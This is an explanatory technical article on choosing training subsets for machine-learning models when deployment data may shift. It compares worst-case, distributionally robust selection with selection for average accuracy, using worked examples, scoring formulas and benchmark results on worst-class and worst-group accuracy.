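# Choosing a training subset for unknown deployment shift: worst-case selection compared with selection for average accuracy

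## Training subsets, deployment shift and the two ways to choose

Training subset selection means choosing which examples in a large dataset to keep before training a machine learning model on them. Each example is usually an input with the right answer attached (its label), such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it. People choose the subset before they put the model into use, and they often use it on data with a different make-up, such as another hospital's patients or another region's wildlife. In *Distributionally Robust Coreset Selection under Covariate Shift*, Tanaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) address the case where deployment data differ from development data in ways nobody yet knows.

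Most selection methods don't account for differences between training and deployment data. They use average-case selection, which chooses the subset that gives the best average accuracy on data like the training data. A smaller group uses worst-case selection, which chooses the subset that performs best on the least favourable distribution in a stated range. The two approaches can choose different examples from the same dataset, even when the subsets are the same size.

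### Why anyone cuts a training set

People usually train on a subset to save time and energy. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, using ImageNet-1K, a standard 130 GB collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. One pass over the data with ResNet-50, a common image-classification network, used 0.394 kWh on a single graphics processor, so 300 passes would use about 118 kWh. Dropping a random quarter of the images cut the time per pass by 24% to 40% and the energy by 24% to 33%, depending on the network.

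Other reasons to train on a subset are limited storage and repeated training. In their survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025) cite devices with hard limits on storage and architecture search, where engineers train many candidate networks on the same data to find a good design. They also describe continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the early ones. A common remedy is to store a few old examples and train on them alongside the new ones, which requires choosing which old examples to keep. Recommender systems face a related problem because their logs of user behaviour keep changing, and *DIET* (2026) is an attempt to compress these logs as they arrive.

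Training on a subset may save less time than it appears to, because selecting the subset also takes time. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, counted selection and training time together and compared methods at eight time budgets on each of two image datasets. Simple strategies did best in all sixteen comparisons: a random subset with equal numbers per class, a fresh random subset for each pass, or the full data for fewer passes. The more elaborate methods must scan the whole dataset before they can discard anything. That scan takes 95% to 99% of their selection time, so keeping fewer examples hardly makes selection faster.

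Reusing a subset across training runs can make up for the computation needed to select it. Wilson and colleagues calculate that if selection takes as much computation as one full training run and removes 25% of the data, it yields a net saving after three or four runs. But reuse doesn't make every method worthwhile. Liu and Han tested Herding, which matches the average features of the subset to those of the full set, and the same simple strategies still won all sixteen comparisons when Herding's selection time was not counted. Someone who trains once and cares only about average accuracy therefore has little reason to use a sophisticated selection method. Selection is easier to justify when many runs share one subset or when memory is the limit. It may also be easier to justify when average accuracy is the wrong target, but these comparisons did not test that.

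### Subsets, synthetic sets and the random baseline

A training subset, or coreset, consists of real examples from the full set, sometimes with a weight on each. Wilson and colleagues reserve "coreset" for subsets with a mathematical guarantee of approximation, while Liu and Han apply it to any selected subset. Data pruning means making a subset by deleting examples. Typically, a preliminary model trained on the full data scores each example, and the examples at one end of the ranking are deleted.

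Dataset distillation instead replaces the real examples with a few synthetic ones, which an optimiser adjusts until a model trained on them is close to one trained on the full dataset. As *DIET* notes, existing distillation methods typically assume a fixed data distribution, so a synthetic set offers no automatic protection if the deployment data change.

The kept fraction is the size of the subset divided by the size of the full set. Many papers report its complement, the pruning ratio, so a pruning ratio of 90% means a kept fraction of 10%.

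Any method has to beat the random baseline, a subset of the same size drawn uniformly at random. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) describes random pruning as a "notoriously strong baseline". Large datasets are repetitive, so a random subset covers most of what they contain. Moser and colleagues reproduce figures from an earlier benchmark on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. A network reached 95.6% accuracy with all the data, 93.3% with a random half and 90.2% with a random 30%. The loss became severe only at smaller fractions, and accuracy was 75.7% with a random 10%.

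A random subset also has, on average, the same proportions as the full set. If 5% of the examples show a rare condition, about 5% of the subset will too. This is an advantage as long as the deployment data have the same proportions.

### How deployment data come to differ

Deployment shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model meets in use.

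In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. For example, a model might be trained on data from mild years to predict a field's harvest from temperature and rainfall. In a run of hot years, a given combination of temperature and rainfall still produces the same harvest, but hot combinations occur more often, and the training data contain few examples of them.

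Subpopulation shift is a change in the shares of groups between training and deployment. For example, a speech recogniser might be trained on recordings that are 95% adult voices and 5% children's, then used in a primary school. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2023) writes the training distribution as a mixture of group distributions, $P=\sum_g a_g P_g$, where $a_g$ is the share of group $g$. The deployment distribution $Q=\sum_g b_g P_g$ contains the same groups with different shares $b_g$. Groups may be classes, demographic categories, or finer divisions that nobody has labelled.

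The categories overlap. The school case is also a covariate shift if the input reveals which group an example belongs to and the labelling rule is the same throughout. A change in class proportions usually isn't a covariate shift, because it changes how likely each label is for an ambiguous input.

A feature can correlate with the label in the training data without causing it or being a reliable sign of it. A shift in this spurious correlation occurs when the link weakens or disappears in deployment. For example, *Mind the GAP* (2024) cites findings that chest X-ray labels correlate with the patient's age, the scanning position and even the font of the printed text. If the sickest patients in one hospital lie down for the scan, a model can score well there by recognising the position, but it will fail in a hospital where everyone lies down.

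This is also a change in group shares if each group is defined by both label and feature. The hospital then has four groups (ill and lying, ill and upright, healthy and lying, healthy and upright), and the correlation exists because two of them are rare. Rare groups can be very small in real datasets. Waterbirds, a benchmark for this problem, pairs two kinds of bird with two kinds of background, and Yang and colleagues count 56 of its 4,795 training images (1.2%) in the smallest group. A random 10% subset would hold about five or six of them.

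### Importance weights

As long as the deployment data stay within the range of the training data, any of these shifts amounts to a reweighting of the training examples. Let $p(x)$ be the density of input $x$ in training and $q(x)$ its density in deployment. The importance weight of an example is the ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

An input that is three times as common in deployment as in training gets a weight of 3. Shimodaira (2000) proposed weighting the training objective in this way. It works because multiplying and dividing by $p$ changes nothing:

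$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]=\int q\,\ell=\int p\,\frac{q}{p}\,\ell=\mathbb{E}_{P}[w\,\ell],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a number for how wrong the model is on an example. The expected loss in deployment equals the weighted expected loss in training. Under covariate shift the weight depends only on the input, since the probability of the label given the input is the same above and below the line and cancels. Under subpopulation shift every example in group $g$ gets the same weight, $b_g/a_g$.

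Reweighting works only within the range of the training data. If a kind of input has zero density in training, the ratio has a zero denominator, and no weighting of the existing examples can stand in for the missing ones. Yang and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of shift, and one of their image datasets, NICO++, has groups with no training images. Subset selection can't help there, and it can create the same problem by deleting all the examples of a small group.

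Shimodaira's analysis also implies that covariate shift matters less as the data grow, provided the model is flexible enough to express the true relation between input and label. Ordinary unweighted training then finds that relation in the limit of unlimited data. Discarding 90% of a dataset moves away from that limit.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is right on 98% of a majority group and 20% of a minority group. In the training data the majority has a share of 95% and the minority 5%. On data with those shares its accuracy is

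$$0.95\times 0.98+0.05\times 0.20=0.941,$$

or 94.1%, which most people would accept. If the two groups are equally common in deployment, the same model scores

$$0.50\times 0.98+0.50\times 0.20=0.59.$$

The same model has both the 94.1% and the 59% accuracy; only the weights on the two groups differ. In terms of importance weights, each majority example now counts for $0.50/0.95\approx 0.53$ and each minority example for $0.50/0.05=10$. Average accuracy on the training distribution did not reveal the problem because it gave the minority group only one twentieth of the total weight.

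Keeping a random subset and applying the weights once the deployment shares are known works poorly when the subset is small. Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples are from the minority, and a random subset of 1,000 contains 950 majority examples and 50 minority ones. Moser and colleagues give a standard measure of how much information a weighted subset carries, the effective sample size $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. With the weights above it is 190, so for this purpose the 1,000 examples are worth about as much as 190 equally weighted ones.

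A selector that still has the full 10,000 examples can do better by keeping all 500 minority examples and 500 of the majority. This gives the two groups equal shares without weights and an effective size of 1,000. The subset has 450 fewer majority examples than the random subset, however, and the model could have used them if the deployment data turns out to match the training data.

### The two criteria

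Let $T$ be the full training set, $S$ a subset of exactly $m$ examples, and $\theta_S$ the model that results from training on $S$. Average-case selection minimises expected loss under the training distribution $P$:

$$S_{\text{avg}}=\arg\min_{S\subset T,\ |S|=m}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta_S)\big].$$

Moser and colleagues give essentially the same definition in their survey, but state the size limit as a maximum kept fraction. Hulkund, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) observe in *DataS3* that existing subset methods for training neural networks rely on this definition's underlying assumption that training and deployment data share a distribution.

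If the deployment is known, the deployment distribution can replace $P$. Hulkund and colleagues study this case, in which the selector has a small sample from the deployment. For a wildlife classifier, they built subsets by hand, keeping images from cameras within 100 km of the deployment's cameras and removing species that do not occur there. Across their five datasets, the best hand-made subsets beat training on all the data by up to 51.3%, but choosing a subset this way requires knowing the deployment.

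Worst-case selection is for the person who doesn't know. It replaces the single distribution with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the range of deployment distributions to guard against, and minimises the largest expected loss within it:

$$S_{\text{wc}}=\arg\min_{S\subset T,\ |S|=m}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta_S)\big].$$

Minimising the largest expected loss over a set of possible distributions is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The set can be described as a range of possible importance weights. *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (2026) takes this approach to a related problem, in which a manufacturer must choose which sensors to build into a product before knowing the conditions in which each customer will use it.

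The earlier example shows how the criteria part ways. Say that subset A produces the model above, and that subset B, of the same size, produces one that is right on 90% of the majority and 80% of the minority. (The figures for B are invented for the comparison.)

| Minority share in deployment | Accuracy with subset A | Accuracy with subset B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (as in training) | 94.1% | 89.5% |
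| 10% | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| 50% | 59.0% | 85.0% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 80.0% |

With error rate as the loss, average-case selection picks A, which is 4.6 percentage points more accurate on data like the training data. Worst-case selection over minority shares from 5% to 50% picks B, whose lowest accuracy in that range is 85%, compared with 59% for A. If the range includes every possible mixture, the worst case is always a deployment made up entirely of the weakest group, because accuracy changes linearly with the group shares and is therefore lowest at an extreme. The criterion is then worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any single group. Yang and colleagues also use this equivalence.

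But a narrower range can reverse the worst-case choice. The two subsets tie at a minority share of about 11.8%. Someone confident that the share will stay between 5% and 10% would pick A even under the worst-case criterion, because its lowest accuracy in that range is 90.2%, compared with 89.0% for B.

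## What selection for average accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Exact average-case selection is infeasible because it would require training a model on every possible subset, so practical methods use approximations that need less computation. Most rank examples by a difficulty score and keep part of the ranking. Others look for a small weighted set of examples that would update the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as the full data.

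### Scoring one example at a time

Two common scores come from Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*. GraNd is the length of an example's gradient, the vector showing how the loss on that example responds to a small change in each parameter:

$$\text{GraNd}_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y;\theta_t)\big\|_2 .$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ training steps, and the expectation averages over training runs from different random starts. The justification is that removing example $j$ from a training step changes the speed at which the loss falls on any other example by at most $c\,\|g_j\|$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of example $j$ and $c$ doesn't depend on $j$. An example with a small gradient therefore can't matter much at that step. An example with a large gradient may not matter much either, because large gradients can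 cancel out. The bound also covers only one removal at a time, and the small effects of deleting 500 similar examples can add up.

EL2N is cheaper to compute. It measures the gap between the predicted class probabilities $p$ and the true label, written as a vector $y$ with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere:

$$\text{EL2N}_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|p(x;\theta_t)-y\big\|_2 .$$

With three classes and a prediction of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the EL2N score is 0.12 if the first class is correct and 1.31 if the second is. Paul and colleagues averaged the score over ten short training runs, deleted the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 and lost no test accuracy. They also reported that another score, GraNd, worked before any training, but withdrew that claim after another researcher traced the result to a software bug.

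The forgetting score of Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counts how often the network gets an example right and then wrong the next time it comes up:

$$F_i=\sum_t \mathbf{1}\big[\text{acc}_i^{t}>\text{acc}_i^{t+1}\big],$$

where $\text{acc}_i^t$ is 1 if the network classifies example $i$ correctly at its $t$-th appearance and 0 otherwise. Examples that the network never learns rank as the most forgotten. In all five of their runs on CIFAR-10, the network never forgot the same 31.3% of the examples once it had learnt them. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the figure was 91.7%.

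Dynamic uncertainty, from He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*, follows the probability $p_k$ that the model gives to the correct label after pass $k$ through the data. It takes the standard deviation over a window of $J$ passes and averages the result over all $K$ passes of training:

$$U(x)=\frac{1}{K-J}\sum_{k=0}^{K-J-1}\text{sd}\big(p_k,\dots,p_{k+J-1}\big).$$

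Examples that the model always gets right or always gets wrong score low. Keeping the highest-scoring examples therefore removes the easiest and hardest ones.

It's also possible to score examples without training on the task first. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, passed each image through a network that had learnt from unlabelled images, which turns the image into a vector $z(x)$. They grouped the vectors into clusters with centres $\mu_c$ and used the distance to the nearest centre as the score:

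$$D(x)=\min_c\left(1-\frac{z(x)\cdot\mu_c}{\|z(x)\|\,\|\mu_c\|}\right).$$

Easy examples are then the typical ones. If labels are available, the average vector of each class can replace the cluster centres.

None of these formulas includes the share of a group in the data, and none depends on what else the subset contains.

### From a ranking to a subset

The same ranking can produce opposite subsets, depending on the selection rule. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, compare four rules. Three keep the examples with the highest scores, the lowest scores, and the scores closest to the median, respectively. The fourth, a stratified rule, divides the ranking into 50 bins and draws at random from each. Paul and colleagues use a sliding window, which keeps a continuous stretch of the ranking, and tune its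 two ends on validation data. When they kept 40% of CIFAR-10, the best window left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and more when they replaced 10% of the labels with random ones.

Whether hard or easy examples are better depends on how much data there is. Sorscher and colleagues found that keeping the hardest examples beats the random baseline when the original dataset is large but does worse than the baseline when it is small. A model trained on little data first has to learn the broad pattern, which easy examples supply. With plenty of data, the model learns that pattern anyway, and hard examples help to fix the exact boundary between classes. Computing time seems to matter in a similar way. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (Wan, Zhang and Jin, 2025) reports a small synthetic experiment in which data with only the simple part of a pattern gave better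 results after short training, while richer data gave better results after longer training.

Scoring examples doesn't by itself determine which ones to keep. In practice, people choose a selection rule by testing on held-out data. If those data have the same make-up as the training set, they will choose the rule that works best for that make-up.

### Matching the full-data gradient

CRAIG, a method from Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, selects examples jointly. It looks for the smallest subset $S$, with a weight $\gamma_j$ on each member, whose weighted gradients add up to nearly the same total as those of the full set $T$:

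$$\min_{S,\gamma}|S|\quad\text{such that}\quad \max_{\theta}\Big\|\sum_{i\in T}\nabla\ell_i(\theta)-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\nabla\ell_j(\theta)\Big\|\le\varepsilon .$$

Solving this exactly is infeasible for large datasets, so CRAIG works with an upper bound on the error. It assigns every example in $T$ to the member of $S$ with the most similar gradient. If $d_{ij}$ is the largest difference between the gradients of $i$ and $j$ at any parameter values, the total error is at most

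$$\sum_{i\in T}\min_{j\in S} d_{ij}.$$

A greedy algorithm starts with an empty subset and repeatedly adds the example that most reduces this sum. Each selected example's weight is the number of examples assigned to it. For strongly convex problems, training on the subset provably ends near the full-data solution, and the bound on the distance shrinks with $\varepsilon$. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues report speed-ups of up to six times for logistic regression and three times for deep networks.

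GradMatch is designed for the same goal but uses another greedy solver, orthogonal matching pursuit (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2021, *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*). At each step, the solver adds the example that best matches the remaining gap and then recalculates all the weights.

CRAIG's target is the plain sum over the training set, in which a group with 5% of the examples supplies 5% of the terms. The maximum in its formula ranges over the model's parameters, so it does not make CRAIG a form of worst-case selection.

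### How much these methods save

Training on a subset reduces total compute only if it saves more than scoring the examples uses. For CIFAR-10, Sorscher and colleagues computed EL2N scores with ten preliminary models, each trained for 20 passes over the full data. Those 200 passes equal one of their normal training runs. Training on half the data saves about half a normal run, so it takes two such runs to save as much compute as the scoring used.

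Test error usually falls as a power of the number of training examples, so slowly that going from 3% to 2% error might take ten times as much data. Sorscher and colleagues argued in 2022 that pruning could make the error fall exponentially instead. Their theory concerns the perceptron, a simple classifier that adds up the weighted features of an input and outputs the sign of the total. One perceptron (the teacher) labels random inputs. A second, briefly trained one (the probe) estimates how close each input lies to the boundary between the classes. A third then trains on the fraction $f$ of inputs estimated to be closest.

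Without pruning, the error falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the number of training examples per parameter. If pruning keeps a fixed fraction $f$ of the examples, the error at first drops exponentially but then returns to the $1/\alpha$ rate. It keeps dropping exponentially only if $f$ shrinks as the original dataset grows and the probe ranks the examples accurately. If the probe's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further gain, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. The exponential rate is also relative to the size of the pruned subset, so sustaining it requires collecting an ever larger original dataset.

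Sorscher and colleagues found faster-than-power-law improvement in image networks over the range they tested, but the gains on ImageNet were modest. Top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if the true class is among the model's five best guesses, was 90.8% with all the data, 89.9% with a random 80%, and 90.7% with the 80% selected using the score that took the most compute. Three of the ten scores led to lower accuracy than random selection at that size.

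Later work narrowed the claim. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that score-based pruning is generally unsuited to keeping about 30% or less of the data, and so can't beat the power law there. Fine-tuning may be an exception, since Sorscher et al. matched full-data accuracy with 10% of CIFAR-10 using a model already trained on a large image collection. On ImageNet, He et al. compared six methods with random selection and found that only two beat it when half the data was kept. With 75% kept, however, dynamic uncertainty reached 79.54% accuracy, against 79.58% for the full data, so dropping a quarter of a large dataset can save compute for someone who will train on the rest many times.

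### From the training average to the deployment

Using such a result to justify a subset for deployment takes an argument with three premises:

1. A model trained on the subset does about as well on average as one trained on the full data.
2. The full data represent the population from which they came.
3. The deployment data resemble that population.

He and colleagues write the goal of pruning as a condition on the average loss. If $\theta_T$ and $\theta_S$ are the models trained on the full set and the subset, and $P$ is the real data distribution, then

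$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta_T)]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta_S)]\Big|<\varepsilon .$$

This condition covers only the premise about the subset and assumes the other two. A deployment shift breaks one of the assumed premises, that deployment resembles the training population. The remaining two premises can still be true, so no test on held-out training data will reveal the problem.

The importance weights from the previous section show how much room the condition leaves. Suppose a group has share $a$ in training, and the subset changes the loss on that group only. The group's loss can then rise by almost $\varepsilon/a$ without violating the condition. If the group has share $b$ in deployment, the average loss there can rise by almost

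$$b\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{a}=\frac{b}{a}\,\varepsilon ,$$

so the shift multiplies the tolerance by the group's importance weight. With error rate as the loss, a tolerance of one percentage point allows a 5% group to lose 20 points, and a deployment in which that group makes up half the data to lose 10. The possible damage is greater still if the subset makes the model slightly better on everyone else, because the gain hides part of the loss.

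Average accuracy alone can't rule out a large loss in one class, even when the gap is as small as the 0.04 points on ImageNet. Each of the 1,000 classes supplies 0.1% of the test images, so a 40-point drop in one class would produce that gap if the rest stayed the same. Vysogorets and colleagues found that dynamic uncertainty removed entire classes when it kept 10% of CIFAR-100.

Violating the premise about deployment isn't always harmful. Sorscher and colleagues tested models on 17 collections of distorted or restyled images. A model trained on all of ImageNet averaged 58.2% accuracy, and one trained on the 60% of images farthest from the cluster centres averaged 57.4%. But these tests change how the images look, whereas the calculation above concerns a change in how common each group is.

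### One average and its reweightings

Gradient matching can succeed perfectly and still leave out a whole group. Suppose a courier company's model has one adjustable number $\theta$, the delivery time in days that it predicts for every parcel. The training data are 100 past deliveries, of which 45 took one day, 50 took two days and 5, all to islands, took 11 days. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, each delivery has the gradient $\theta-y$, and the full-data gradient is

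$$100\,\theta-(45\times1+50\times2+5\times11)=100\,\theta-200 .$$

A single two-day delivery with a weight of 100 has the gradient $100(\theta-2)$, which equals the full dataset's gradient at every value of $\theta$. The error $\varepsilon$ is therefore zero, although the subset keeps only 1% of the data and contains no island delivery. Training on either dataset gives a prediction of two days.

Now suppose island deliveries rise from 5% to half of all parcels. The shares are those of the earlier worked example, so the importance weights are again 10 for the rare group and about 0.526 for the rest. The reweighted full data have the gradient

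$$100\,\theta-(0.526\times145+10\times55)\approx100\,\theta-626,$$

and the best prediction becomes 6.3 days. The subset still gives two days, because no positive weight on a two-day delivery moves the point at which its gradient is zero. Before the shift the two datasets were interchangeable, and the full one was no better at predicting island deliveries. The difference is that the full dataset still has the examples that a correction needs.

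A model with a separate parameter for island addresses would make this exact case impossible, because mainland deliveries would not affect that parameter and a perfect match would have to include an island delivery. But CRAIG accepts an error of up to $\varepsilon$, and its greedy algorithm adds whichever example most reduces the sum of distances from all examples to their nearest kept example. Suppose adding another mainland delivery would reduce this distance by 0.2 for each of 50 examples, and adding a first island delivery would reduce it by 1 for each of 5 examples. The mainland delivery reduces the sum by 10 and the island delivery by 5, so the algorithm adds the mainland delivery. It may reach its target before it adds any island delivery.

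### Keeping rare examples by accident

Keeping the hardest examples could protect rare groups even if nobody intends it. A preliminary model trained on few examples of a rare group may make larger errors on them and so give them high difficulty scores. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 examples with 500 from a minority, suppose every minority example scored higher than every majority example. Keeping the hardest 1,000 would then retain the whole minority, as the deliberately balanced subset did, but the other 500 would be the hardest majority examples rather than typical ones.

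Dharmasiri and colleagues measured how well each score singles out the examples that go against a spurious correlation, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Their measure, average precision, is 100% if a score ranks all such examples first and roughly equal to their share of the data if the ranking is random. On Waterbirds, the forgetting score reached 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random ranking. EL2N beat random on all five datasets. Distance to a class centre did little better than random on the more realistic datasets, for example 5.2% against 5.0% on a set of urban car images.

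Selection for average accuracy may keep a rare group by accident, but it does so reliably only if the group is hard for the preliminary model. A rare animal with distinctive markings may be easy to learn from a few photographs, which would then get low difficulty scores and be among the first removed.

The difficulty also has to come from rarity, not from wrong labels. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the examples with changed labels became the most forgotten. In such a dataset, mislabelled examples alone could fill a 10% subset. The usual remedy, which the sliding window and dynamic uncertainty both use, is to drop the highest-ranked examples, but the rare examples would be among them. Paul and colleagues acknowledge this conflict, citing earlier theory by Feldman in which memorising the only example of a small subpopulation can improve accuracy.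 They advise caution about excluding high-scoring examples without a validation set. A validation set with the same group proportions as the training data would contain few examples of the rare group, so it wouldn't settle whether excluding high scorers is safe for a shifted deployment.

The sizes of the dataset and the subset also matter. When data are scarce, average accuracy favours keeping the easiest examples, so rare examples with high scores are dropped first. When Paul and colleagues kept only a very small fraction of the data, hardest examples first, accuracy fell sharply. They suspect that the subset had lost an entire subpopulation of significant size because it held only high-error examples. The lost group would be an easy one, and it could just as well be the group that becomes more common in deployment.

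Finally, the model has to learn from the rare examples that remain. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that choosing difficult examples could weaken the spurious correlation in a subset, but that this didn't reliably make a model trained on it more accurate on its worst group.

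## How pruned data performs on classes and groups that average accuracy hides

Papers on pruning methods usually report only average accuracy. Two benchmark studies also measured how pruning affected accuracy where it was lowest, one across classes and the other across groups that combine a class with a spurious feature.

### The weakest class

Vysogorets and colleagues compared random pruning with five selection methods. Four of them each rank examples by one score: GraNd, EL2N, forgetting or dynamic uncertainty. The fifth picks examples that together cover the preliminary model's feature space. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes) and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and averaged each result over three runs. They recorded worst-class accuracy, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst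 class, and the standard deviation of accuracy across classes.

No method was best everywhere. Dynamic uncertainty was arguably the strongest on average accuracy for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it did badly on all the class measures. It left some CIFAR-100 classes with no examples at a kept fraction of 10%. At small kept fractions, it pruned most heavily from the classes on which a model trained on the full data was least accurate. This is probably because examples the preliminary model always gets wrong score low, and a class it never learns consists mostly of such examples.

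Deleting a hard class can even make sense if only average accuracy matters. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, and the weakest had an accuracy of 35.8% with the full data, so getting every example of it wrong lowers average accuracy by 0.36 percentage points. Deleting it also leaves room in the subset for more examples of other classes, which might help more. But the model will misclassify every example of the deleted class, however common that class is in deployment.

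The CIFAR-100 results for three of the methods show how differently worst-class and average accuracy can change. Each cell gives worst-class accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Kept fraction | Random | GraNd, hardest kept | Forgetting, most forgotten kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33.0% (68.2%) | 39.0% (69.3%) | 33.3% (69.4%) |
| 50% | 30.1% (64.8%) | 31.7% (58.5%) | 34.0% (65.2%) |
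| 30% | 24.7% (59.1%) | 12.3% (40.4%) | 26.3% (56.1%) |
| Full data | 35.8% (70.0%) | | |

With half the data, GraNd is 6.3 points worse than random on average but slightly better on the worst class. That advantage may be noise, because Vysogorets and colleagues set aside half the test images for validation. This leaves about 50 per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by two points in any one run. GraNd's collapse at 30% is far too large to be explained by this noise.

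Random pruning also hurts the weakest class, although it keeps the class proportions roughly the same. On TinyImageNet, halving the data at random cut average accuracy from 61.6% to 53.6% and worst-class accuracy from 17.8% to 10.0%. Both fell by about eight points, but that was over 40% of the original worst-class accuracy. A subset can therefore have higher worst-class accuracy than a random subset and still be much worse than the full data.

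Score-based pruning also changes the class proportions, even in a dataset that starts out balanced. Sorscher and colleagues measured class balance on ImageNet by averaging the ratio of the smaller class's size to the larger's over random pairs of classes. Every score they tested made the class sizes less equal, whether they deleted the easy images or the hard ones. In many classes most images had very low scores, while in others most had very high scores, so cutting either end of the ranking removed far more images from some classes than from others. In their main ImageNet experiments, they therefore kept at least half the images each class would have had under equal pruning. Results were worse without this minimum. The modest gains described in the previous section thus came from combining a difficulty score with a minimum size for each class.

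Text data can lose most of a class after even less pruning. *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) reports that deleting the easiest 20% of a training set removed almost all of its sexist texts, leaving the model too few examples to learn to detect them. The less common class was the easy one, so keeping hard examples did not protect it.

### Groups that break a spurious correlation

Class labels come with the data, so anyone can check whether pruning has shrunk a class. Groups defined by a spurious feature are harder to monitor because the feature may be unlabelled. Dharmasiri and colleagues used eight image datasets and two text datasets in which the spurious feature is known. They combined the four selection rules from the previous section with five difficulty scores, which were EL2N, forgetting, the uncertainty of the predicted probabilities, distance to a cluster centre, and distance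 to a class centre. They compared the resulting subsets with random selection and with a subset in which the group sizes were as equal as possible. Balancing the groups requires group labels, which the other methods don't use.

To measure how strongly a subset ties a feature $a$ to a class $y$, they define its bias level:

$$\text{bias level}=\max_{y,a}\frac{P(a\mid y)}{P(a)} .$$

The bias level is 1 if the feature is as common in the class as in the whole dataset. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds appear over water, but only about 26% of all images show water, so the bias level is 3.67. It also depends on class sizes. If the dataset had as many waterbirds as landbirds, and 95% of waterbirds still appeared over water, about half the images would show water and the bias level would be about 1.9. For two classes of equal size and two equally common features, the maximum is 2, reached when no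 counterexamples remain.

Dharmasiri and colleagues equalised the classes in every subset, as far as the data allowed. Even their random subsets have roughly equal classes, so they differ from a plain random baseline wherever the original classes are unequal. Balancing the classes separates the effect of spurious correlations from the loss of whole classes, but their results therefore exclude the damage from changed class proportions.

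On UrbanCars-C, where the spurious feature is an object typical of the city or the countryside, a random 10% subset had a bias level of 1.92. Keeping the hardest 10% by EL2N lowered it to 1.54, while keeping the easiest 10% raised it to 2.0, leaving hardly any counterexamples. The rules based on distance to a cluster centre all gave 1.92 or 1.93.

They then trained a model on each subset. The next table shows worst-group accuracy when 40% of the data is kept, with average accuracy in brackets. Coloured MNIST contains handwritten digits, and each digit usually has its own colour. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or neutral, with groups that depend on whether the comment mentions an identity such as a religion. CelebA contains faces labelled blond or not blond, with gender as the spurious feature.

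| Dataset | Random | Hardest by EL2N | Easiest by EL2N | Random with equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% (96.6%) | 74.6% (98.0%) | 30.2% (95.2%) | 83.3% (97.7%) |
| Coloured MNIST | 62.0% (99.8%) | 87.2% (99.9%) | 0.0% (98.4%) | 84.4% (99.9%) |
| CivilComments | 77.4% (88.8%) | 63.0% (84.3%) | 43.2% (68.1%) | 72.0% (89.6%) |
| CelebA | 58.9% (93.4%) | 38.3% (94.9%) | 79.0% (88.0%) | 71.1% (92.6%) |

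Models trained on the hardest and easiest subsets of Waterbirds differ by less than three points in average accuracy but by more than 44 points in worst-group accuracy. A model trained on the easiest 40% of Coloured MNIST has an average accuracy of 98.4% but misclassifies every example of at least one combination of digit and colour.

At this size, keeping the easiest examples by EL2N did worse on the worst group than random selection on nine of the ten datasets. Keeping the hardest did better than random selection on six, worse on three and equally well on one. Hard examples are the better choice more often than not, but CivilComments and CelebA are large exceptions.

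Subset size affects worst-group accuracy even when the examples are chosen at random. Reducing a random subset of Waterbirds from 60% of the data to 5% lowered average accuracy by two points, from 97.3% to 95.3%, but lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 22 points, from 67.3% to 44.7%.

A gap of a few points on one dataset is weak evidence for any rule, since Dharmasiri and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs. They treat the group-balanced subset as an upper bound, but random selection beat it on CivilComments and two other datasets when 40% of the data was kept. On CelebA, keeping 60% instead of 40% lowered the group-balanced result from 71.1% to 56.7% and raised the random one from 58.9% to 73.3%. The 44-point gap on Waterbirds is much harder to dismiss, particularly as hard examples also did better than easy ones on most of the other datasets.

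### Why a less biased subset can do worse

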